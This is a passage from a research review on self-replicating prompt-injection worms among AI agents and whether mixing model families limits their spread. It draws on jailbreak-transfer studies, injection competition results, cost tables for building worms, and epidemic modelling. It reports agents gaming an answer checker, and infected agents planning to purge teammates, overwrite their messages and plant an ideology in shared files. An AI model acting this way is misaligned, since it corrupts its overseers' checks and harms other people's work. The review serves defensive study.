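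Other agents reversed infections. When the researchers added a warning about self-spreading ideas to the clean agent's system prompt, the clean agent often persuaded the infected one to rewrite its settings. One cured agent left itself a note that described how the worm had misled it and advised consulting other agents when in doubt.

In the terms used earlier for image worms, a refusal lowers the transmission probability, and a cure also raises the recovery rate. A few agents that cure their neighbours could therefore protect a network better than the same number that only ignore the worm. In a mixed network, a resistant model might cure a more susceptible one. But the agents that cured others had received an explicit warning, and nobody has tested whether an unwarned Sonnet agent could talk a Gemini agent out of a worm.

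Agents have also challenged one another without any such warning. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) quotes DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to cheat the system that checked their answers, and the trick spread through a shared library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Other agents eventually denounced the cheating without outside intervention. The case suggests that spontaneous resistance can come too late to prevent an outbreak, although nobody had planted a worm.

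Infected agents may also act against agents that resist. In the coding teams running Gemini 3 Flash, agents with harmful ideologies commonly discussed converting or "purging" the others. One proposed isolating a teammate that had not replied and overwriting its messages. Another wrote a script to insert the ideology into every file in the shared folder. A resistant model in such a team would keep encountering the message in its own work, and the infected agents could undo that work without persuading the model.

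## Why do some attacks carry over from one model to another?

A worm can cross from one model family to another only if both have the weakness it exploits. An optimised string exploits the internal workings of a particular model. A plain-language instruction exploits the tendency to follow reasonable requests, which every developer trains into an assistant. A hidden statistical trace exploits associations found mainly in closely related models. Mixing model families in a network should therefore help much more against worms that use optimised strings or hidden traces than against worms that use plain-language instructions.

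### Strings of near-gibberish

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find short strings of near-gibberish that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The search requires access to a model's weights, so they ran it on small open models, mainly versions of Vicuna, and then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which Zou and colleagues suggest may be why the GPT models were so vulnerable.

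Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found much less transfer. They repeated the search and tried the strings on 13 open models, with more varied requests and a stricter test of whether an answer was harmful. The strings worked on only some of the models. The average effect was zero on three models, one each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, that had been trained for safety on comparisons of better and worse answers. Strings built on one size of Llama 2 did not carry over reliably even to another size.

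Many of these strings were weak even against the models they were built for. The researchers built three strings for two Llama 2 models together, and two of the three drew no harmful answers from either model. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that the search doesn't reliably produce transferable strings, but they don't claim that none exist. An attacker can discard the failures and keep one good string, so the averages understate what a patient attacker could do.

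Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for what distinguishes the strings that do transfer. They built 10,000 for each of four open models and measured how each string changed the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had found that this activity differs between harmful and harmless requests along one main direction, v, and that pushing a model along v makes it refuse. If a is the activity for a harmful request on its own and a′ is the activity once the string follows it, then

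push = a·v − a′·v

Attack strings that transferred tended to have a large push, which means that the request no longer registers as something to refuse. Strings built on Llama 3.2, the better defended of the two models, worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than strings built on Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2.

These experiments tested chatbots, but *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared two ways of hijacking agents, near-gibberish strings and readable instructions written and revised by another language model. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the strings succeeded 24.1% of the time and the readable instructions 45.2%. Injections built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and even readable instructions developed against GPT-5 itself succeeded only about 5% of the time.

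*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also points out that agents rarely repeat a near-gibberish worm word for word, and that a paraphrase destroys it. Such a worm could still spread through software that copies text automatically. Otherwise, a mixed network should resist this kind of text worm better than any other.

### Plausible requests

Plain-language instructions carry over better from one model to another. AgentWorm's fixed templates infected models from five developers, and the email in OpenAI's tests that asked for a reply in Spanish would look like a routine request to almost any assistant. The most detailed measurements come from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI developers and two government institutes.

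*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through text in emails, files and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

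The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on 15 models, including the models those attacks had originally worked on. Four models could not process images, so the organisers did not run attacks that needed images on them.

| Model the attack first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% or more | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% |
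| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a resistant model usually worked on more vulnerable ones, but they seldom transferred in the other direction. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw a similar pattern with worms that spread by persuasion, which carried over better from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemini 3 Flash than from Gemini to Claude.

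Selection explains some of this asymmetry. Only a strong attack can beat Opus, and a strong attack will tend to beat weaker models too. Dziemian and colleagues also argue that attacks that beat Opus exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks. Different models tend to fail on the same texts. Against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the original competition, 16% of all the attacks succeeded, compared with at least 44% of those that had beaten Opus.

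How far an attack spreads in a mixed network depends on which model the attacker developed it against. An attack developed against Qwen would probably stop at an Opus agent. One developed against Opus would work on most other models about as often as it works again on Opus, so adding those models to the network would hardly slow it. In the Qwen case, the protection comes more from having one very resistant model than from variety. Variety did help a little among the vulnerable models, since only a quarter of the attacks that had worked on Qwen also worked on some of the others.

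The matrix has several weaknesses as evidence about worms:

- Only 44 of the attacks came from Opus, and each attack had one try per model. Even on the model it had originally beaten, an attack often failed the second time.
- Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.
- They also knew the agent's conversation and the exact action they needed to trigger. A worm's author knows neither for most of the agents it reaches.
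- Nobody asked the agents to copy the attack. An agent that obeys one harmful instruction may still leave the worm out of what it writes.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan has held further rounds up to August 2026, so the matrix covers models that developers have largely replaced.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which attack success was close to 100% across a wide range of models. This shows that attackers can find some text that breaks almost any given model, but not that the same text would break them all. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that readable jailbreaks developed on one open model also worked at high rates on the leading closed models.

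### Preferences hidden in numbers

Some traits pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A developer tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls and has it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes anything that isn't a number. The developer then trains a "student" model on the lists, and the student often comes to prefer owls too.

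Cloud and colleagues concluded that, for number lists, this works only if teacher and student started from the same base model. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer between different base models. The training method also matters. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time if training could adjust all its weights, and 87% of the time if training was restricted to a very small adjustment.

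*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait such as loving owls corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and pushing the model in that direction also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Directions extracted from several models accounted best for text written by the same model and less reliably for text from other model families. For two sibling models in the OLMo family, each model's direction accounted for the other's text in every test.

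Transfer through ordinary prose is less restricted. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), teacher models with a hidden liking for, say, Catholicism or the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and the researchers removed every answer that seemed to reveal it. The liking still passed from Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 to student models from other families in nearly every combination. However, later studies cited by Feng and colleagues found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which careful readers could often spot. If these traces explain the transfer, the students learned from hints in the meaning of the text, which any model can read.

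All of these experiments trained the student, which changed its weights. Agents in a network usually just read each other's messages, so Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether reading is enough. They ran chains of six agents on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and picked those that most increased the model's preference for a particular animal, such as 613 for lions. They told the first agent to love the number and to spread that love. Then they asked each agent for its favourite animal and discarded the few conversations that had mentioned the target animal.

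With the numbers chosen for lions, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as normal on average, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. The normal rate was tiny, and talking about any number raised it. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the first agent named lions about 20 times as often and the sixth about twice as often. Only three of the ten animals tested still showed a statistically significant effect at the end of the chain. Chains running Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

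The effect on honesty was smaller still. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers that made the model more truthful with numbers that made it less truthful. Accuracy on a test of common misconceptions differed by an average of 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. An explicit instruction to mislead lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

Weckbecker and colleagues expect the link between a number and an animal to be specific to each model, though they did not test a network that mixed models. If they are right, a Llama agent in a chain of Qwen agents might pass on a preference for the number 613 without becoming more likely to favor lions, and the preference for lions could reappear in the next Qwen agent.

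### Why different families fail alike

Many companies adapt the same open model to their own purposes, so models with different names can share an origin. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that the adapted versions keep many of the original's weaknesses. The researchers used only the internal activity of Llama 2 to predict whether a jailbreak would work on an adapted version they had not examined, and they were right about 75% of the time or more.

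Developers of separate families also train on much of the same public text, which may lead their models to represent it in similar ways. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured the similarity of 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly, then calculated how much two models' lists overlapped. They also tried 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good guide to whether it would work on the other. Low similarity did not guarantee protection, because some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses.

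Distillation, or training one model to imitate another's outputs, makes the two models more alike. Angell and colleagues tested this on three pairs of models from different families. For instance, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with some of Qwen's own refusals. Jailbreaks built on the student then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the training data included none of that model's responses to harmful requests. This fits the suggestion that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's outputs helped attack strings built on Vicuna transfer to GPT models. Developers may not disclose whose outputs they trained on, so a buyer who picks two brands for variety can't easily tell how different the models are.

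Similar safety training can create similar weaknesses. Meade and colleagues found that models trained to refuse by imitating example answers looked safe when asked directly, but near-gibberish strings easily got past their refusals, including strings built on other models. Models trained by comparing better and worse answers were much more resistant. Two companies that rely on imitation could therefore end up with the same weakness even if their models have nothing else in common.

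Models also tend to make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so in 97% of such cases. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly stated connection, did so in more than 99%. Agreement was higher between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models, so it may increase as models improve.

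*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in 15 models. Those that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Answering a question about Colombian law incorrectly is very different from obeying an injection, so the competition results are better evidence about attacks. Still, the exam results suggest that a mixed network will often contain some model that resists a given text, while most of its models fail together. The resistant model can protect others only if it is on the worm's route.

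### Trying one message on every model

An attacker who knows that a network runs on different models can test each message on several models before releasing it. Zou and colleagues did this in 2023, when they built attack strings against several open models at once. The work on image worms showed that an image tuned to eight models can jailbreak all eight. If the attack is written in plain language, the attacker needs only a customer's access to the models and can work without their weights.

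One of the competition's participants seems to have found a formula that works widely. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that differed by only a few words. The largest group, all from one person, contained 63 attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together, these attacks worked on nine models in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The changes needed were small, though no single version necessarily worked on all nine models.

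The effort needed to find a working worm depends heavily on the model. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* reports this effort for each of its document worms. For each worm, an AI agent, with some human guidance, revised a text until it reached a second assistant in more than half of its test runs.

| Target model | Test runs in the search | Cost of calls to the target | Test runs that reached a second assistant |
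|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 109 | $1.71 | 92% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 372 | $33.18 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 932 | $89.44 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4,002 | $198.58 | 13% |
| Grok 4.6 (search stopped early) | 571 | $58.97 | 13% |

For GPT-OSS and Kimi, the first texts tried were already good enough or close to it. Luna needed about 37 times as many runs as GPT-OSS, and almost nothing worked for a long stretch of the search. Trouble with different hosting companies inflated the DeepSeek figure.

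The researchers stopped working on Grok 4.6 because of the cost, when texts were reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. The rate for Luna was about 10% after a similar number of runs, and the attack on it eventually succeeded, so they expect that one on Grok would too. A single earlier case is weak evidence for that. But even the attack on Luna cost under $200, not counting the search agent or the researchers' time, and that amount would deter very few attackers.

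Each of these searches targeted a single model. Nobody has published how much searching it takes to find one self-replicating text that works on several model families, and the answer depends on how much their weaknesses overlap. Suppose one candidate text in 100 works on model A and one in 100 works on model B. If the two models fail independently, only one text in 10,000 works on both, so the search takes 100 times as long as it would for one model. If half the texts that work on A also work on B, one in 200 works on both, and the search takes only twice as long.

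The competition results are much closer to the second case, at least for an attacker who starts with the most resistant model. Of the attacks that beat Opus, 44% to 81% also worked on each of the other models. An attacker with a supply of these would need to try only one to three, on average, to find one that worked on a chosen second model. Making the text copy itself on both models, or extending it to a third or fourth model family, would take further work.

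## How much mixing would it take to stop a worm?

Mixing model families stops a worm only if the worm rarely crosses between families. The faster it would spread if every agent ran the same model, the rarer those crossings must be. A worm that barely sustains itself in a same-model network can die out in a network of two families even if it crosses between them fairly often. A worm that spreads as readily as AgentWorm did in the laboratory might survive in a network of five families, even if contact between agents of different families were only a twentieth as likely to cause infection as contact between agents of the same family.

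### Counting infections family by family

In a same-model network, R = c·p. Here c is the number of contacts an infected agent has while it is infected, and p is the transmission probability. With several families there is no single p. A review, *Mathematical epidemiology*, explains that when groups differ in susceptibility, one has to follow the infections in each group separately. Epidemiologists do this with a next-generation matrix, a table with one row and one column per group. The entry in row i and column j is the number of infections that one infected member of group j causes in group i. If agents meet at random,

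K_ij = c · f_i · p_ij

where f_i is the share of agents that run family i, and p_ij is the probability that a sender from family j infects a receiver from family i in one contact. R is the largest eigenvalue of this table, the definition that *Petri nets in epidemiology* also gives. In practical terms, it is the factor by which infections multiply from one generation to the next, once the split of infected agents between families has settled down.

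In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper from a Tencent laboratory, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) set up the same matrix for agents from different model families. They warn that R can't be calculated just from a benchmark of how often a model misbehaves in one step, because it also depends on how often agents make contact and how soon they recover. Any R calculated from published success rates is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast.

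### Families of equal size

Suppose n families have equal shares of the network. A contact within a family infects with probability p, and a contact between families infects with probability τp, so τ measures how easily the worm transfers between families. The worm never crosses between families if τ is 0, and it spreads between them as easily as within them if τ is 1.

An infected agent has c/n contacts with its own family, which cause cp/n infections. It has (n − 1)c/n contacts with other families, which cause (n − 1)cτp/n. Every family is in the same position, so the total is the same whichever family the agent belongs to, and that total is R:

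R = c · p · (1 + (n − 1)τ) / n

If c = 5 and p = 0.84, AgentWorm's overall success rate on Minimax-M2.5, then R is 4.2 with one family. With no transfer between families, R falls to 2.1 with two families, 1.05 with four and 0.84 with five, so the fifth family stops the worm. But with five families, R returns to 1 if τ is only 0.048, which means that about 4% of contacts between families cause an infection.

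If a worm spreads more slowly, τ can be much higher before the worm sustains itself. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* measured an R between 1.3 and 2.1 among assistants that exchanged documents, depending on the model. The table shows the limit on τ for R = 1.3, R = 2.1 and the example.

| Number of equal families | Same-model R of 4.2 | Same-model R of 2.1 | Same-model R of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Spreads even with no transfer | Spreads even with no transfer | 54% |
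| 3 | Spreads even with no transfer | 21% | 65% |
| 5 | 5% | 35% | 71% |
| 10 | 15% | 42% | 74% |
| No limit | 24% | 48% | 77% |

The last row matters most for anyone thinking of adding more families, because R approaches c·p·τ as n grows. If τ is above 1/(c·p), no number of families will stop the worm. In Gray Swan's competition, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on most other models about as often as they worked again on Opus. If a worm transferred that well, τ would be close to 1 and mixing would achieve almost nothing. A worm built from near-gibberish could have a τ near 0. Nobody has measured τ for a worm that has to copy itself.

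The families also have to be of similar size. With no transfer, each family has its own R of c·f_i·p, and the worm survives if R is above 1 in the largest family. In the example, this means no family could have more than 24% of the agents. If one family had 60%, its R would be 2.5, and splitting the other 40% among a dozen families would not change that.

A worm with an R below 1 can still infect other agents. The expected number of infections here, counting the first agent, is 1/(1 − R), according to the formula that Wu and colleagues at Tencent give for outbreaks below the threshold. With five families, that is about six agents if there is no transfer and 39 if τ is 4%.

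R also does not include every agent the worm harms. Suppose half the agents run family A and half run family B. Infected A agents infect both families equally well, but B agents never pass the worm on. R is 2.1, the same as if the worm could not transfer between the families, but the payload also runs on many B agents.

### One text that works on every family

AgentWorm's templates worked on models from five developers, at success rates of 84%, 78%, 56%, 56% and 40%. If these rates depend only on the receiving model, an equal mix of the five has an average rate of 63%, so R = 5 × 0.63, or about 3.1. This assumption is most plausible when the worm travels by web link or add-on package, since every victim then reads the original text.

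To bring R from 3.1 to below 1, agents that the worm can't infect at all, added at random, would have to make up about 68% of the network (1 − 1/3.1). If R is calculated from the share of agents that passed the worm on, whether or not they ran the payload, it is 3.7 and the immune share would have to be 73%.

A network made up entirely of Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five, would have an R of 2.0. So the mix is safer than running Minimax everywhere but less safe than running Kimi everywhere. More generally, when p_ij is the sender's tendency to spread the worm multiplied by the receiver's tendency to accept it, the R of a mixed network is the average of the same-model values, weighted by each family's share. Mixing then helps only by replacing susceptible models with resistant ones. Variety itself helps only if the worm's text works on some families and fails on others.

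### Five contacts, or five per cycle?

Both numbers in the example are rough. The 84% is a full-cycle success rate, used as a stand-in for the transmission probability. It excludes cases where an agent spreads the worm without running the payload, but the test conditions also inflate it, because the channel was quiet and the infected agent could try up to three times.

The assumption of five contacts is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues chose five as a conservative number of peers, but they count five per interaction cycle, while R includes every contact an agent has while it is infected. Their R₀ of 4.2 is therefore the number of new infections per cycle. An agent that stays infected for ten cycles has ten times as many chances to spread the worm, and AgentWorm's victims never removed it themselves.

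They projected what this would mean for 40,000 OpenClaw agents that all run the same model. In each cycle, operators clean a share γ of the infected agents, which can then catch the worm again. The infected share settles at

1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + kp)

where k is the number of contacts per cycle. With k = 5 and Minimax agents, the outbreak gets close to this level within seven or eight cycles. The first two rows below are from their projection. The third applies their formula to a network of five equal families and a worm that infects only one of them, at Minimax's rate, so that an infected agent meets one susceptible family member per cycle instead of five.

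| Network | Infected, 5% cleaned per cycle | Infected, 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| All Minimax-M2.5 | 97% | 58% |
| All Kimi-K2.5 | 95% | 37% |
| Five families, no transfer | 18% (92% of one family) | Dies out |

With occasional cleaning, mixing limits the worm's spread but doesn't stop it. R within the affected family is still about 12, and by the same formula it would take about 80 families of equal size to bring it below 1. With fast cleaning, mixing is just enough to stop the worm, which would persist if agents could not be cleaned in the same cycle they were infected. The benefit of mixing therefore depends heavily on how quickly infected agents are reset.

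Zhang and colleagues conclude that cleaning alone cannot prevent infection across the whole ecosystem. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because it implies that cleaning 81% of infected Minimax agents per cycle, or 67% of Kimi agents, would end the outbreak. In practice, though, few operators could clean that many.

The projection also assumes that agents keep meeting new peers. An agent that only meets the same five peers can't infect more than five, however long it stays infected. In *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS*, each assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from others over a whole run in the lightest workflows and 4.6 in the busiest. Five contacts per infection looks about right or a little high for short collaborations of that kind, but it is probably much too low for a public channel that strangers keep joining.

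### Clusters and hubs

The calculations so far assume that agents meet at random, which probably makes mixing look more effective than it would be. A company often buys one model for all its staff, and the staff's agents mostly deal with each other. Suppose 80% of each agent's contacts are within its own family. A worm that can't cross families then has an R of 5 × 0.8 × 0.84 = 3.36 and infects most of the family where it starts. If five families met at random, its R would be 0.84.

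This protects the other families only if transfer is exactly zero. With τ at 5%, each infected agent would infect an average of 0.04 agents in other families, so a thousand infected agents would cause about 40 such infections. Each of these could start a new outbreak in a family where R is also above 3.

In the example, the worm dies out only if less than 24% of an agent's contacts are within its own family. With five equal families mixing at random, that share is 20%, so even slight clustering is enough to undo the protection. A network could do better than random by giving neighbouring agents different models. In 2004, O'Donnell and Sethu treated the same problem in ordinary software like colouring a map, so that machines in direct contact run different programs wherever possible. Neighbours are harder to identify when agents share documents, because every agent that reads a file is in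 effect in contact with the one that wrote it.

Some agents also have far more contacts than others. Suppose one agent in ten has 23 contacts and the rest have three, which still averages five. If busy agents receive as much as they send, 46% of all contacts reach one of them, so a newly infected agent has about 12 contacts on average. R in a same-model network rises from 4.2 to about 10. Five model families with no transfer between them no longer stop the worm, because R is still about 2.

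Defenders can also take advantage of hubs. If the busy tenth of the agents ran a model that was immune to the worm, R in the same network would fall from 10 to about 1.4. Making a random tenth immune would lower it only to about 9. In this example, R depends far more on which agents run the immune model than on how many model families the network contains.

Real networks probably fall between these cases. In the 30-assistant workflows, a minority of assistants caused most of the infections. *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* reports that the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. But an assistant that many others read doesn't necessarily read much itself. If hubs write a lot but read little, the worm reaches them less often, and R rises less than in the example.

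Uneven spreading also makes an outbreak depend more on chance. An R above 1 makes an outbreak possible but doesn't guarantee one, although Zhang and colleagues write that it does. More than half of the infected assistants in those workflows infected nobody, so a worm released into a single assistant could easily die out there, even in a network where R is 2.

### Does unequal susceptibility slow an outbreak?

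*From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, 2026) models an epidemic in a population of mixed susceptibility. Each individual has a fixed susceptibility λ, escapes a total exposure of a with probability e^(−λa), and recovers with immunity. The paper proves that R and the early growth of the outbreak depend only on average susceptibility. For a given average, any variation makes the final outbreak smaller, because the most susceptible individuals catch the disease first and those who remain are harder to infect.

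The size of this effect depends on the kind of variation. The following three networks all have an R of 3.1, with five contacts per infection and immunity after cleaning, and their final outbreaks follow from the same equations:

- If every agent has the same 63% chance of infection per contact, the worm eventually reaches 95% of agents.
- If the agents are split equally among AgentWorm's five models, with their different rates, it reaches 93%.
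- If the worm always infects 63% of agents and never infects the others, it reaches 60%.

Differences between models of the size found in AgentWorm's trials therefore barely matter. Only complete resistance in part of the network makes a large difference. The three outbreaks would also look alike early on, so a team watching the first infections couldn't tell which kind of network it had.

Izyumtseva and colleagues caution that the result depends on what is held fixed when comparing the two populations. If they have the same average resistance rather than the same average susceptibility, the uniform one may have a much smaller outbreak. They also cite work by Andersson and Britton on a related model. In that model, variation shrinks the outbreak of a very contagious disease but can enlarge that of a less contagious one, and a uniform population always has the lowest chance of a large outbreak.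 The claim that diverse populations are safer therefore can't be judged true or false unless it specifies what they are being compared with.

Whether an agent's resistance lasts also matters. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (Jędrzejewski and Mendes, 2026) distinguishes models in which individuals keep their traits from models in which they draw new ones at every step. If traits are redrawn, the outcome depends only on their average, but if they are fixed, two populations with the same average can end up in quite different states.

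A 40% success rate against Kimi could mean that each contact has an independent 40% chance of infecting an agent. Five contacts would then infect a Kimi agent 92% of the time, so its resistance would mostly delay infection. The rate could also mean that the worm always works on 40% of Kimi agents, because of their settings or tasks, and never on the other 60%, in which case further contacts would change nothing. AgentWorm's trials suggest some of both, since retries helped the worm much more against DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi than against GLM-5.

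### More families, more ways in

Mixing models also makes it more likely that a new worm can infect at least part of the network. Suppose each model family independently has a 30% chance of being vulnerable. A network that runs on one family then has a 30% chance of being entirely vulnerable. In a network of five families, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but the chance that all five are vulnerable is only 0.2%.

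On average, 30% of agents are vulnerable whether or not the network mixes models. Mixing replaces a moderate chance of losing the whole network with a high chance of losing part of it. That helps if the main worry is losing the whole network, but it makes things worse if any single agent can leak an important secret, because the attacker then has five chances to find a way in.

The 83% and 0.2% figures both assume that each family's vulnerability is independent of the others'. If families share weaknesses, as the transfer results suggest many do, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is lower and the chance that all are is higher. Mixing families then adds less risk that a worm can infect some part of the network, but also gives less protection against it infecting every family.

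### The older argument about software

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley made much of this argument in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997). They observed that manufacturers produce identical copies of each system, so an attack that works on one machine works on thousands. If attackers had to tailor each worm to a particular machine, they wrote, it would take so much more work that only valuable targets would be worth attacking. They pointed out that the Morris worm could infect only a few types of machine.

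They proposed automatically varying whatever a program's specification leaves open, such as where it keeps things in memory, without changing its behaviour or requiring everyone to buy different software. To demonstrate this, they changed a compiler to add between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to certain blocks of memory. The padding broke an existing attack on a Linux printing program because the attack relied on an exact distance in memory. The modified programs ran at about the same speed.

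This suggests why variety may protect less against prompt worms. An attack string tuned to one model's weights resembles the Linux attack, because it relies on details that users don't care about and that differ between models. A worm in plain language relies on the model reading text and following the instructions in it. Forrest and colleagues would have kept that behaviour the same on every machine, and customers want it from every model.

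The argument became public in September 2003, when seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft's dominance. Geer restated the case in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a short exchange with a critic. His main worry was cascade failure, in which each compromised computer becomes an attacker. A cascade spreads most easily when all machines are identical, because the attacker has no decisions to make and only has to find the next machine.

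Aucsmith replied that companies standardise because it makes systems cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and that diversity would force them to rewrite their own applications for each new platform. An airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design fault in one of them. He also argued that even diverse organisms share much of their basic biochemistry because it is the most efficient.

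The first objection is weaker for language models because an agent framework can often switch between them with little rewriting, although each one still needs testing. The second is stronger because instruction-following is a shared mechanism of the kind Aucsmith had in mind, and a developer can't remove it without making the model useless.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Some engineers had assumed they would, and had proposed running several versions and taking a majority vote. The experiment used 27 versions written separately to one specification. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, reports that each version went through a million automated tests and that the results rejected independence at the 99%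 confidence level.

The individual versions were extremely reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that several failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had limited their conclusion to the one program they tested. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could establish independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that assuming independence isn't safe.

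Those programmers worked separately, and nobody was attacking their programs. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on the outputs of each other's models, and a worm's author can search for inputs that make several models fail. The assumption that failures are independent is therefore worse for model families than it was for the 27 programs.

Variety can still help when models share some failures, because a mixed network needs only a low enough τ, not perfect independence. Later researchers also tried to design independence in. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues run automatically altered variants of a program on the same input and watch for differences in behaviour. For certain classes of attack, they can build the variants so that an input that compromises one can't compromise the others, because they know which property of the program each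 attack depends on. A plain-language worm depends on a model's obedience to text, and it is hard to see how two useful models could differ completely in that.

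## What has happened when different models shared a network?

Only two published experiments appear to have released a self-replicating attack in a network that mixed model families, which is the direct way to measure how often a worm crosses between them. Both used the infectious image on a mixture of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Neither isolates the effect of mixing models, because Gu and colleagues had fitted the image to both models in advance and the Cowpox test also varied the retrievers.

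There seems to be no comparable test of a text worm. Zha and Wang's worm crossed between agent frameworks, which is not the same as crossing between models, and in *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* every assistant in a workflow ran the same model. But researchers have seen other things pass between different models, including a hiring bias and a way of cheating. These experiments can show whether agents from one model family take up what agents from another write, but they provide less evidence about whether the agents would then pass it on.

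### A biased agent on a panel

In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested panels of four agents that screened job applicants. Each agent judged a different aspect of the applicant, such as experience, and gave a score from 1 to 5. It then read the other agents' scores and reasons and scored the applicant again, for five rounds in all. The researchers told one agent to favour stereotypical hiring choices, and withdrew the instruction after two rounds. To measure bias, they compared the scores for 40 versions of each résumé, representing different genders and ethnicities.

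When all four agents ran the same model, the bias spread to the whole panel and persisted after the instruction was gone. The researchers then gave each agent a different model and tried the biased instruction on each agent in turn. The bias still spread and persisted, and the researchers conclude that mixing models brought no noticeable benefit.

This is fairly good evidence that one agent can influence agents running on other models without anyone tailoring the message to each one. But every agent on the panel read the biased agent's own reasons during the first two rounds, so the bias had to spread only one hop. Ganesh and colleagues did not add a new agent later to see whether it would catch the bias from the others, and a worm would have to spread that way. Members of a hiring panel are also there to compare opinions, so they have more reason to listen to each other than two assistants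 that share a chat channel.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reported a similar result for teams of ten debating agents, split evenly between two small open models. One team combined Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, and the other combined Llama with Ministral-3-8B. After three rounds of debate, agents in the mixed teams gave the most common answer among their peers about as often as agents in same-model teams did. This measure can't distinguish agents that gave in from agents that would have chosen the same answer anyway. The Qwen and Llama team was also less accurate on a set of hard arithmetic problems, getting 33.7% right, while a team of Qwen agents got 58.8%.

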